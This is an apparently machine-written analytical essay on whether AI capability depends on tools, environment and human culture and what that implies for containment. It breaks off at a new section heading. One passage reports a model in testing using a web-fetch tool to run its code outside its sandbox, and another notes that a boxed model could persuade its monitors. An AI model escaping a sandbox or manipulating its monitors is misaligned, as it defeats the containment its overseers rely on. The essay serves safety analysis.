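# Does AI capability depend on environment and culture, and what follows for containment?

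## The claim, its three versions and the terms

An AI model can score very differently on the same questions depending on what it has to work with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model, reports results on 100 tasks in reading specialised charts, such as survival curves and wind roses. The model scored 42.6% using its weights alone (the numbers fixed by training), and 86.2% when it also had a small computer on which to run code and a tool for cropping the image. Working with other agents mainly increased speed. On 166 tasks that ask for a working copy of a program without its source code, a team of five agents running the same model reached a pass rate of 60% in half the time that one agent needed, but used more computation. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a set of 69 problems in mathematical construction, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found valid answers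 to all of them without tools, but that code and web access raised its score for answer quality from 91.90 to 143.16.

Results like these bear on whether capability is a property of the trained network alone or of the whole system, which also includes the network's tools, the other agents it works with, and the institutions and data around it. On the first view, tools merely help express a capability the network already has. The answer matters for AI safety because many proposed safeguards work by cutting a model off from its surroundings, and because every safety test is run in surroundings the tester chose.

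### Models, environments and containment

A *model* is the trained network with fixed weights, without the software around it. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that runs a model as an agent: the prompts, the loop that feeds each result back to the model, the memory, and the rules for calling tools. A *tool* is anything the model can call while it works, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker. The *environment* is everything outside the model that its performance draws on: the scaffold, tools, other agents, people, institutions and data.

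*Containment* is any measure that limits what an AI system can reach or affect. *Boxing* is running the system cut off from outside networks, with only a few monitored channels in and out. An *access restriction* limits who may use a model, or which tools, data and services the model may use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a current example, in which two products share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. The restriction changes what a given user can get from the model without changing its weights.

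### Two views of where capability sits

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, took the whole-system view in a 2017 essay, arguing that "intelligence is necessarily part of a broader system" (quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, 2017). In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy credits human success mainly to *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Levy argues that intelligence without it can achieve less than most people suppose. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect the next leap in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, 2026). *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) counts cultural transmission among the things a general intelligence needs.

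The most exact statement comes from Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022). They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent and its context together, because changing the context generally changes the agent's performance. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a bulb socket. Only the whole assembly has the disposition to light a bulb.

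That argument establishes that performance needs both parts, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't establish how hard each part is to replace. A missing piece of wire matters little if there is a drawer full of wire in the next room. Containment depends almost entirely on how easily a system could find or make a substitute for whatever its keepers withhold.

The rival view is that a sufficiently able mind can build whatever surroundings it needs. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the reply to Chollet. Yudkowsky grants that no mind solves problems independently of its environment, but he objects to the step from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down". His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and became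 far stronger than human players, who had centuries of recorded games to learn from. He also imagines an AI that can design proteins to order, and asks why it would still need most of what the human economy makes. Even Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems developing a cumulative culture of their own.

The protein case is a thought experiment, but Anthropic found a similar, smaller case in testing. A model could use its tool for fetching web pages at any address to send its own code through public third-party services. This gave it a second tool, a way to run that code outside the sandbox (the closed-off computer meant to hold it). Anthropic then limited the fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. The example only partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the method depended on an open channel to the web.

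### Three versions of the claim

"Capability depends on the environment" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences.

*Dependence in learning* is the claim that a mind needs culture or an environment to acquire its capability. Language models look like a clear case because they learn from human writing; Evans and colleagues call every parameter "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample for culture, though only within Go. It learned without using human games, but it needed the rules and a great deal of practice. Where this version holds, isolating a system after training does not remove what it learned. A developer who wants a model to lack some piece of human knowledge has to change its training.

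*Dependence in use* is the claim that a trained system needs an environment to perform well while it works. The chart-reading result fits this claim, but the research mathematics result in the same system card mostly does not. On 49 problems drawn from recent papers, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, though Anthropic warns that some of the source abstracts may have been in the training data. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference between the two results lies largely in the tasks. Where dependence in use holds, isolation lowers capability by a measurable amount, for useful work as well as dangerous work.

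*Dependence in effect* is the claim that a system needs outside resources to turn good answers into changes in the world. According to Anthropic, its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but a circuit design does nothing until somebody obtains the parts and assembles them. The company also judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and in that scenario the person, the materials and the workplace are all outside the model. If this version is true, what matters most is control over outside resources such as laboratories, money, computer accounts and people willing to act.

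Any one of these versions can be true of a system while another is false. Mythos 5.1 got its mathematics from human culture and then needed almost no help to use it. A system that reads charts may depend heavily on its tools, yet its work is finished once it displays the number. A model that could recite a chemical procedure from memory would need no tools to answer, but it would need a laboratory to produce anything. Evidence for one version is therefore weak evidence for the others. Children need a culture to grow up clever, but this does not show that a finished model needs one while it runs. If a model depends little on its environment in use, confining it leaves it nearly as able as before, including at persuading whoever monitors the channel.

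### Performance as a function

It helps to write the relation down. For a given task and a given budget of time and computation, performance is

*P* = *f*(*m*, *s*, *t*, *a*, *d*)

where *m* is the model, *s* the scaffold, *t* the tools, *a* the other agents (people and organisations as well as AI systems) and *d* the outside data. What the tools add is then the difference between two values of the function, one with the tools and one without:

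*f*(*m*, *s*, *t*, *a*, *d*) − *f*(*m*, *s*, ∅, *a*, *d*)

For Fable 5.1 reading charts, this comes to 43.6 percentage points. For Mythos 5.1 on research mathematics it is about 2.6.

How much a tool helps depends on the other inputs, such as the model and the scaffold, so no single figure can describe its effect. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that operate a phone through typed commands. Four extra tools raised the success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model in the comparison, by 11.8 points in one scaffold and 14.3 in another, and changed no other combination of model and scaffold by more than 1.4 points. Part of the reason is that the new tools handled quotation marks and special characters, which agents often get wrong in raw commands. The tools substituted for a skill that the stronger models presumably already had.

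Tools can also help stronger models more than weaker ones. Economists call an input a *complement* when it makes another input more productive, as a laboratory does for a chemist. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn pictures of machine parts into code for three-dimensional designs, and were scored on how well the resulting shape matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Tools raised the older Fable 5's score from 0.376 to 0.675 and the newer Fable 5.1's from 0.437 to 0.843, a larger gain for the better model. However, Opus 5 started lowest of the three at 0.366 and reached 0.821, so a score without tools is a poor guide to the gain. If tools are complements, restricting them for containment reduces the strongest models' performance most, whereas it has little effect on those models if tools only make up for skills that weaker models lack.

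Models can still be compared despite interaction. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is "incommensurable among agents", with no common scale, but *JFinBench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this holds in practice. It tested 12 models on questions from Japanese financial certification exams, first without tools and then with a terminal and the web. Every score rose with the tools, and the gap between the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and the best proprietary one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. Yet the order of the models changed little. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the same three models led both times. This suggests that differences between models survive a fairly drastic change of environment, though results from one kind of exam in two settings cannot rule out larger reversals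 elsewhere.

In these terms, containment removes or shrinks arguments of the function. A strict box sets *t* to nothing and reduces *a* and *d* to the few people who watch the channel and whatever material they pass in. An access restriction removes particular tools, data or users. Neither changes *m*, so dependence in learning doesn't help containment once training is over. Dependence in effect needs a second function, because *P* measures only how good the answers are. The change a system makes in the world is *E* = *g*(*P*, *r*), where *r* is the outside resources that carry the answers out, and a keeper can hold *r* down even when *P* is high. In this notation, Yudkowsky's objection is that *t*, *d* and *r* may over time become products of earlier performance, and then the arguments a keeper removed can come back.

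A test, by contrast, fixes the arguments at chosen values. An *isolated test* evaluates a model without the tools, partners and people it would have in use, and an *embedded test* evaluates it together with them. The choice between them can change a score by several points even when the model stays the same. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists Claude Mythos 5's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, as 88.0 for a single agent and 93.3 for several agents working together.

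*Elicitation* means using prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. In the formula, the tester looks for the highest *P* by varying *s* and *t*, and also *m* if the model is trained further. Nobody can try every combination, so the best recorded score is a lower limit on what the model could do. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on translating advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 of its 341 tasks in the benchmark's standard agent loop and 218 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the standard loop. In 18 of the 20, the model took the same mathematical approach under both scaffolds, but the run in the standard loop stopped before the last steps of the proof.

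## The argument from human culture, and whether it carries over to machines

Writers who argue that capability lies outside the individual mind take much of their evidence from anthropology. Humans have settled deserts and the Arctic and developed science and engineering, yet a person cut off from other people's accumulated knowledge often does badly. Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is and whether it applies to machines.

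### Explorers, apes and children

Levy's best-known example comes from the Arctic. In 1846 sea ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's British expedition at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. Franklin was on his fourth Arctic voyage, his crews had prepared well for a long stay, and the Netsilik Inuit regarded the island as rich in resources, but Franklin and all his men died. Just over fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

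Those skills were hard to guess. To make a parka, people stretched, scraped, moistened and restretched caribou skins, then sewed them so the parka held heat but let moisture out. They wore three different layers of stockings under two kinds of boots. Inuit in the central Arctic built snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside. The walls stayed near freezing, so they did not melt. Generations had worked this out in small steps, and Levy doubts that any one person could have invented it all, or perhaps even learned it all.

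The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia failed in a different way. In 1861 local Aboriginal people gave its members cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers then turned down further help and made their own. They ground the seeds and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast the seed cases first. The cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths. The explorers could not tell from the finished cakes what they had done wrong.

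Neither story is a controlled experiment. Franklin's and Amundsen's expeditions differed in size and equipment as well as in their relations with the Inuit. The men in both stories were also hungry, had a year or two to find an answer, and could not survive many failed attempts. Still, they were intelligent adults with a rich technical culture of their own, and they couldn't reinvent somebody else's in time.

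Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of what sets humans apart. The first, the general intelligence hypothesis, is that humans are better at thinking about everything. The second, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that the difference lies mainly in social skills that appear early in life and let children take part in a culture. The team favoured the second. They gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children of about two and a half, who were too young to read or attend school. The Los Angeles Times, in *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, reported that the tests took five hours and that the apes, aged 3 to 21, lived in African sanctuaries.

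The physical tasks dealt with objects, space, quantity and cause. The children and the chimpanzees each got 68% of them right, according to *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, a page of AI-assisted research notes. The social tasks dealt with understanding other minds, learning from them and communicating. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children outperformed both ape species on these tasks.

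This is good evidence that humans don't start life with a general advantage in reasoning about objects, but weaker evidence that capability lies outside the individual brain. The social skills that the children showed are abilities of individual brains, even if children need other people to develop them. A designer who wanted a machine that learns well from others could try to build those abilities in.

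Children also copy more faithfully than apes. In an experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with its tines pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees given the rake turned it over and used the flat side, which worked better. Children mostly copied the adult. Levy argues that children do this because copying has generally served humans better than working things out, since local methods contain more knowledge than any learner could produce alone.

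### Henrich's model of skill and population

If skill depends on copying, then the number of people available to copy should matter. Henrich (2004) models this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Each of *N* learners has a skill level *z* at a task such as making nets, and everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn by watching. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a lucky mistake or an experiment occasionally leaves a learner better than the person copied. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use to describe extreme values.

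The change in average skill from one generation to the next has two parts. Suppose the most common skill level in the population is μ. For a Gumbel distribution the average is then μ + βε, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The best of *N* people can be expected to reach about μ + β(ε + ln *N*), so the best person is ahead of the average by β ln *N*. That is the gain from choosing whom to copy. The people who copy the best person end up, on average, at −α + βε relative to that person's skill, and for hard skills this is a loss. Adding the two parts gives the change in average skill:

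Δ*z̄* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero. Solving for *N* gives the smallest population that can avoid losing the skill:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − ε)

When α/β is 5, the exponent is about 4.42 and the population needs about 83 learners to sustain the skill. It needs about 616 when α/β is 7 and about 4,550 when α/β is 9. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the requirement by about 2.7. Large populations therefore have only a modest advantage under this formula, since doubling the number of learners raises the highest sustainable α/β by just 0.69. Variation also helps, because a skill that people copy badly but in many different ways can improve faster than one where everybody makes the same mistake.

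Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 7,000 years ago to 15:1 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimates that the island had roughly 800 effective learners, enough under the formula to sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3. On this account, isolation left Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, so the hardest skills decayed while easier ones kept improving.

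A cold, wet climate doesn't explain the pattern well. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived about ten degrees of latitude further south and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with groups to the north.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the assumptions and the history used to link population size to skill. In simulations, the link disappears if people copy the most common behaviour or learn only from a parent. If they copy at random, it holds only within a certain range of population sizes. Studies of small societies mostly find that children learn chiefly from their parents.

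Henrich had partly anticipated this. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole rate of change is multiplied by *p*, but the threshold *N*\* does not change. This holds for any *p* above zero. When *p* is zero, the formula gives no change at any population size, which agrees with what Vaesen and colleagues found for learning from parents alone. So a good deal depends on how often people in ancient societies sought out the best expert, and the surviving evidence cannot settle that.

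The Tasmanian record is a more serious problem. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shell, all of which took more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled while swimming beside them.

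Comparisons across many societies also go mostly against the model. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex technology. Neither of those two controlled for specialisation, which is more common in large societies and lets a few people practise a hard craft far more. In the surveys of hunter-gatherers that *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reviews, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) suggests that contact between groups could explain why the findings conflict.

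Laboratory experiments are split as well. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the model on groups of different sizes, and *Nature* published a commentary on their experiment titled "group size determines cultural complexity". Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains of learners on tasks such as tying complicated knots. Newcomers who could watch five earlier participants made much more progress over the generations than those who could watch only one, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*.

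In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay and colleagues (2019) found that paper planes flew farther over successive generations of participants when each participant saw one earlier plane-maker's work, but not when each saw the work of two or four. Participants who learned alone, by trial and error, improved about as much as those who saw one person's work. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several planes at once may have overloaded people's working memory, making it harder to pick out the best features to copy. If so, the obstacle was a limit of human memory that need not apply to a machine.

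Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, give the most balanced result. They had people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts, and varied how the participants could reason, copy and connect. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected. But individual reasoning was also important in producing the innovations. The general claim that people achieve more by building on each other's work is therefore better supported than Henrich's particular claim that the number of people sets the level of technology.

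### Levy's inference from people to machines

Levy uses this research to argue that superintelligent machines would be less threatening than many people fear. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human success depends mainly on cumulative culture. Intelligence is necessary for it but not sufficient.
2. People expect a more intelligent machine to gain mastery over humans because they believe that intelligence gave humans mastery over everything else.
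3. That belief is false, so it gives no good reason to expect intelligence alone to produce mastery.
4. Nothing in principle prevents machines from developing a cumulative culture, and machines that did so could be expected to surpass people as they are now.
5. Groups reason better when their members hold different views, and human cultures are a ready source of different views.
6. Machines with a culture would therefore have a reason to keep humans alive, thriving and at work on questions that interest the machines.

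The argument from 1 to 3 removes one reason to expect machines to dominate, but it does not show that they would fail to. Levy acknowledges this, noting that people can outcompete birds without learning to fly. He then considers how a machine might manage without culture. Human reasoners tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and argument within a group corrects for this, so a machine designed without the bias might not need the group. Levy replies that some mental shortcuts are unavoidable, because almost anything could be relevant to a decision. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the weather, the price and where one is going next. He adds that bias may be useful in a group, where each person works hard to find faults in everyone else's theory.

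Levy also raises the possibility that a machine could absorb human culture from digitised books, journals and newspapers, then add its greater intelligence. This seems more pressing now than it did in 2016. Levy thinks it would be enough only in a world that had stopped changing, because the stored knowledge would go out of date. He also notes that some practical skill may be impossible to learn from text. Both points are reasonable, but in making them Levy concedes that a machine could acquire much of human culture by reading. Today's language models do begin with a large store of written culture, so the dispute shifts from whether machines have culture to how quickly what they have learned goes out of date and what it leaves out.

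Henrich's formula shows how machine culture could differ from human culture. A human learner sees only what an expert does and has to infer the skill behind it, which is why α is usually large. A computer can copy a trained network exactly, which makes α and β both zero. Average skill then stays the same, and keeping a skill requires no minimum population. Any improvement has to come from new attempts. If a machine makes many attempts and keeps the best, the number of attempts can replace the number of people in the model, though how well groups of AI agents manage this in practice has to be tested by experiment. The machine must also be able to tell which attempt is best. It can do that immediately for a finished game of Go, but testing whether a new kind of parka keeps a hunter alive may take a winter.

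The conclusion about human diversity is the weakest part of the argument. Levy concedes that machines might simulate different viewpoints, and relies on real human ones taking fewer resources to use. He also thinks humans would be more valuable to machines if they didn't fall too far behind, and expects machine discoveries to spread to people and help them keep up. Even if all this holds, machines would have this reason to value people only while people were useful, and only as many people as they found useful. Levy says his case is not decisive.

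### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on at great speed. He says a mind develops together with a body, an upbringing and a set of problems, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping, much as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't by itself make a factory produce more. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, which would then become one more contributor to that civilisation. Yudkowsky's reply quotes the essay passage by passage.

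One of Chollet's arguments rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, such as those of being an octopus or a human.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because the real world contains only a tiny and very orderly selection of all possible problems. He gives the example of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another head after *h* heads and *t* tails is (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule initially favors neither heads nor tails, and it learns to predict any fixed bias fairly well. It would be useless in a universe where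 the past gave no information about the future, but ours is not like that. People are more general than the rule because they would also notice a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails. Similarly, humans can work on the Moon, even though evolution never prepared them for it, because physics and inductive reasoning still work there.

This reply refutes the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but it doesn't settle how much experience a general learner needs before it can do something useful in a new place. Franklin's men, for example, had the general intelligence to learn how to survive in the Arctic, but they still starved.

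Chollet's other main evidence is feral children, who grew up without human company. He says they never develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language even after they return to society. Yudkowsky compares this with sight. The visual part of the brain does not develop properly without light during childhood, because light was always present during evolution and genes came to depend on it. If one child in ten had grown up in darkness, humans would probably have evolved some way to cope. Likewise, human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop alone. This doesn't show that such a brain is impossible or that an engineer couldn't build one, just as engineers can build wheels even though animals never evolved them. The objection is sound, so feral children are poor evidence about machines in either direction.

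Chollet also argues that if brains were what limited achievement, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the great problems and taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains are very similar. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so the range of human achievement does not show the limit of what a different kind of mind could do. Someone who had met only the cleverest chimpanzees might conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because culture is a large part of what separates people from chimpanzees, and Levy and Herrmann's team would say it is the larger part.

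AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, is a better example. Its predecessor AlphaGo started by learning from a large collection of human games, but less than two years later AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play without them, using a simpler design. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general system could not do the same for reasoning or science. He says human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since there were no aliens to teach it.

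Go suits this method unusually well. The rules fit in a small program, the machine can play millions of games without touching the outside world, and every game ends with a clear winner. Mathematics with a proof checker and software with good tests are similar, because the machine can check quickly and easily whether it succeeded. Medicine is very different because the patient's body is outside the computer. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can replace centuries of human culture where it can generate its own reliable feedback. Extending this to all of science is a conjecture, which Yudkowsky supports mainly by asking critics where the dividing line would be. A plausible dividing line is how quickly and easily the machine can get feedback.

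Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. The match is good evidence that many minds together can be worse than one. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the match has no bearing on whether he needed a chess culture to become so strong.

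Elsewhere Yudkowsky makes an estimate that partly supports Chollet. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by only 50 times, because the researchers would have to wait for their computations. With ordinary researchers and computers a thousand times faster, he guesses it might speed up by at most five times. Both writers believe that surroundings slow an intelligent system down, but Chollet thinks they hold it to roughly the pace of civilisation, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that a system held back by a factor of twenty could still change the world very quickly.

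### Byrnes and culture without a teacher

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, draws the opposite conclusion from human history. He argues that since humanity needed no outside help, groups of sufficiently capable AI systems need not depend on humans either. Today's AI systems, he says, can do parts of large projects but need people to set them tasks and keep them on course. He asks the reader to imagine humans who could do parts of a project only if angels kept stepping in. Real humans have no such helpers, and groups of them have founded companies and gone to the Moon.

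Byrnes's explanation is that one brain design, simple enough for the human genome to specify, invented farming, science and computers without changing. A person can take up industrial design or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot with the same kind of brain. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to learn in a similar way. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also started from nothing. Most of the work on AlphaZero went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that level took little more.

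Language is Byrnes's most interesting case. Children who grow up together without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed Nicaraguan Sign Language. A child alone, like the feral children, does not develop a language. The Nicaraguan children needed each other, but not a language handed down from earlier generations. That kind of company may be easy to supply for an AI system, since one computer can run several copies of it.

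The argument shows that a culture can start from nothing, which undermines any version of the claim that requires culture to come from outside. But it treats humanity as a single learner, and humanity took a very long time to develop its culture. Levy observes that our species emerged about 200,000 years ago but modern behaviour appeared only about 50,000 years ago. Since then intellectual mastery has grown enormously, although intelligence has probably grown much less. If a fixed brain design was enough, something else must explain the long delay and the later acceleration, and accumulated knowledge is the obvious candidate.

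Byrnes would answer that machines can learn faster. He expects future systems to be able to train from scratch to the level of an adult human in perhaps a couple of weeks, and lists their possible advantages over people: greater speed and size, exact copying, and the ability to merge what different copies have learned. These would remove many of the delays in human culture, where every child has to start again, but they would not make crops grow or experiments finish any sooner. His forecast also depends on a new kind of AI that nobody has built.

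### The version that survives

The claim of dependence in learning holds, but in a weaker form than Chollet or Levy wanted. A capable system has to get its knowledge from somewhere. Inherited culture is a very efficient source, but a system can also build up knowledge by trying things and keeping what works, as AlphaGo Zero did in three days and humanity did over tens of thousands of years. How long this takes depends less on the number of minds than on how quickly and reliably they learn which attempts succeeded.

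The human evidence offers much less support for dependence in use, the claim that a finished system needs its surroundings to work well. People divide up knowledge partly because no one can learn all of it. A hunter relies on whoever knows how to sew parkas, and a surgeon on whoever makes the instruments. A single model can hold far more written knowledge than any person, so it has less need for partners, but it still needs current information and somewhere to test ideas. The members of Franklin's expedition were already educated adults when they failed, but they lacked knowledge that the Netsilik had and could have taught them. A system that brought that knowledge with it would not be in their position, so their failure does little to support dependence in use.

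None of this has much bearing on dependence in effect. An Inuit hunter who knows how to make a parka still needs caribou skins, and so would a machine. Byrnes thinks that AI systems could manage without people after very little preparation if enough computer chips already existed. That claim is about factories, power supplies and robots, so evidence about explorers and feral children can't show whether it is true.

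A developer who isolates an AI system from human culture should therefore expect it to improve unevenly. The system could keep improving at tasks where it can check its own answers, such as games, programming and formal mathematics, but improve much more slowly at tasks that require results from laboratory experiments, field studies or patients.

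## What training on human text stores inside a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict text. Its weights start as random numbers. Software cuts a large body of writing into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads a stretch of them and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The prediction error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the human author wrote. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Norway is Oslo", the loss on "Oslo" is 2.30 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Repeating this process over billions of tokens is called *pretraining*.

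A language model learns facts because they help it predict text. A network that has picked up some chemistry is better at guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook, so training favours weights that capture some chemistry. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from a collection of library books, and went through the text about 2.6 times. With more than seven tokens for every weight, the network mostly has to keep patterns that recur, and it loses a lot of the detail.

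Developers then usually add *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good output. The reward can come from people who rate its answers or from a practice environment, such as mathematics problems with known answers or a programming task with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. It can learn methods this way that nobody wrote down, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Evans and colleagues report that models rewarded only for accuracy start to reason in a way that resembles conversation, with objections, checks and attempts to reconcile different views. They also report that strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. Human writing is full of arguments, so the reward may be bringing out a habit the model had already learned in pretraining.

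Both stages change the same weights. A copy of the finished model on a disconnected computer therefore keeps what it learned from books and from practice.

### The library view and the objection to it

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Technologies in this class let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, condenses many facts about production into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. A large model condenses text in a similar way. Borrowing a phrase, they call models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the image format that discards detail to save space. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot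 for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

They say that agents perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. They accept that a machine might do this one day, but not that larger models of the present kind will. They also expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in new ones. Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, have since restated the view in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to treat large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

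The account of where the knowledge comes from is convincing, but models now produce results that were in nobody's text. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of expressions, identified a pattern in the simplest cases and conjectured a general formula that the human authors had not found. Another version of GPT-5.2, running in a scaffold, derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. The humans chose the problem, set up the framework and checked the answer.

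Farrell and colleagues' account allows for some of this, because they say that models reorganise what they summarise and might find connections that no person has noticed. Their comparison with library card catalogues is harder to defend, since no catalogue has ever supplied a proof that its readers lacked. The difference is important for containment because a disconnected model can still work out things that its training text did not contain, whereas a disconnected catalogue is only a fixed list of old knowledge.

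### What disconnection takes away

How much a model loses offline depends on what it has stored in its weights. Tools barely helped Claude Mythos 5.1 with research mathematics, but on the Japanese financial exams they narrowed the gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models. The open-weight model probably gained more because it had stored less and so had more to look up, although the tools also let it calculate.

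Models may depend more on outside sources for specialist subjects. Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* describes a study with Cornell University in which experts scored six systems' answers about high-temperature superconductors. The two best, NotebookLM and a custom-built system, both drew on closed collections of quality-controlled sources. But the six systems differed in other ways, so the ranking doesn't show how much the sources helped.

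David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for the same effect in correlations between test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with complete results on five tests. One possible cause is that all these models learned from overlapping text. On four tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer links the fall to models delegating reasoning to tools, but the later group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

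A disconnected model also has no information about events after its *training cutoff*, the date of its latest training text. Luo and colleagues measured this effect by giving models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculating how improbable the wording was under each model, in bits per byte of text. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed little change across the whole period.

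*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar test on nearly 5,000 events with Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Events after the cutoff were more surprising to the model. The rise was most noticeable for the 1950s and 1960s, and then it levelled off. This suggests that a model's general knowledge of the world goes out of date over decades, even though a particular fact, such as who is president, can be wrong the next day. The results for the first years after the cutoff are less reliable, because the training data accidentally included some text from the 1930s and 1940s.

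### Models trained only on old books

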